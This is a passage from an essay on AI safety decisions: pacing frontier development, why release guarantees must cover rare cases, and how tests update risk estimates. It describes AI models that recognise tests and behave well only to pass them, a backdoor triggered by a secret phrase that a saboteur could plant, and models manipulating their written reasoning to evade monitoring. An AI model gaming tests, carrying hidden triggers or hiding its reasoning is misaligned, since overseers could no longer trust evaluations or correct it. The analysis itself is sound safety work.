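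Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent AIs from fully taking over their own development. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level. The waits would then add up to only 84 days.

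Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants a much longer delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because developers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. A short wait could still be useful if it gave testers time to find a fault before it spread to the next generation. Whether 14 days is long enough depends on how quickly testers can find such faults, which we can't learn by surveying possible minds.

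### What a guarantee has to cover

Someone deciding whether to release an AI may want not only a forecast but a guarantee that every system that passes certain tests is safe. That guarantee would be false if even one dangerous system could pass. Existence claims therefore matter a great deal for this decision, though they are of very little use in forecasting.

The difference between forecasts and safety decisions came up in the discussion of Zoellner's post. He wanted to "average over all possible paths for AGI development", and thought expert surveys and prediction markets were the best way to do it. A commenter answered that, where extinction is at stake, "We don't get to overlook even one plausible case." The two roughly agreed on the odds, but the commenter thought a 2–20% chance of extinction would justify mobilising the whole planet. A forecast alone can't settle whether to act, because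 that also depends on how much people would lose and what it would take to reduce the risk.

A guarantee still needs a reference class. A program could behave perfectly unless somebody types a particular 20-character phrase. With 30 possible symbols, there are about 3.5 × 10^29 such phrases, so a tester who tried a billion of them would have about one chance in 3.5 × 10^20 of finding the right one. We can describe a program like this for any phrase, so no practical amount of testing could rule out every describable mind that would pass the tests and then do harm.

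A tester can ignore some describable minds, such as AIXI, because nobody could run them. But a programmer could easily write the program with the secret phrase. Ordinary training might be very unlikely to produce it by accident, but a saboteur could produce it on purpose. The guarantee therefore has to cover anything that someone with access to the system could have put in it, unless the developers can show that nobody tampered with it.

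Rare cases also matter more as people build more systems. If each new AI has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred will be. AIs that share data and methods tend to share flaws, so all hundred are more likely to be safe, but one flaw could affect many of them at once.

Tests can change which class deserves the most attention. Suppose the forecaster's AI takes a test that every harmless system passes. The test catches 90% of the harmful systems made by present methods and half of those made by new human methods, but none of those made by the chain of AI designers, because they recognise the test and behave well. If her AI passes, the chance that it is harmful falls from 16% to:

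(0.0035 + 0.0375 + 0.0495) ÷ (0.0905 + 0.8405) = 9.7%

The numerator is the chance that an AI is harmful and passes. The denominator adds the 84.05% chance that it is harmless. Passing the test lowers the estimated risk, but it raises the chain's share of that risk from 31% to 55%. Repeating the same test wouldn't reduce the risk from the chain. The tester would need a different kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the system's internal workings or a record of how its designers made it.

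Developers may also lose testing methods they now rely on. OpenAI watches for misaligned plans by reading the reasoning its models write out before they answer. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. A test that worked on one generation may therefore miss the same fault in the next. When the methods of building AIs change, developers have to show again that a dangerous system couldn't pass the tests, even if the tests haven't changed.
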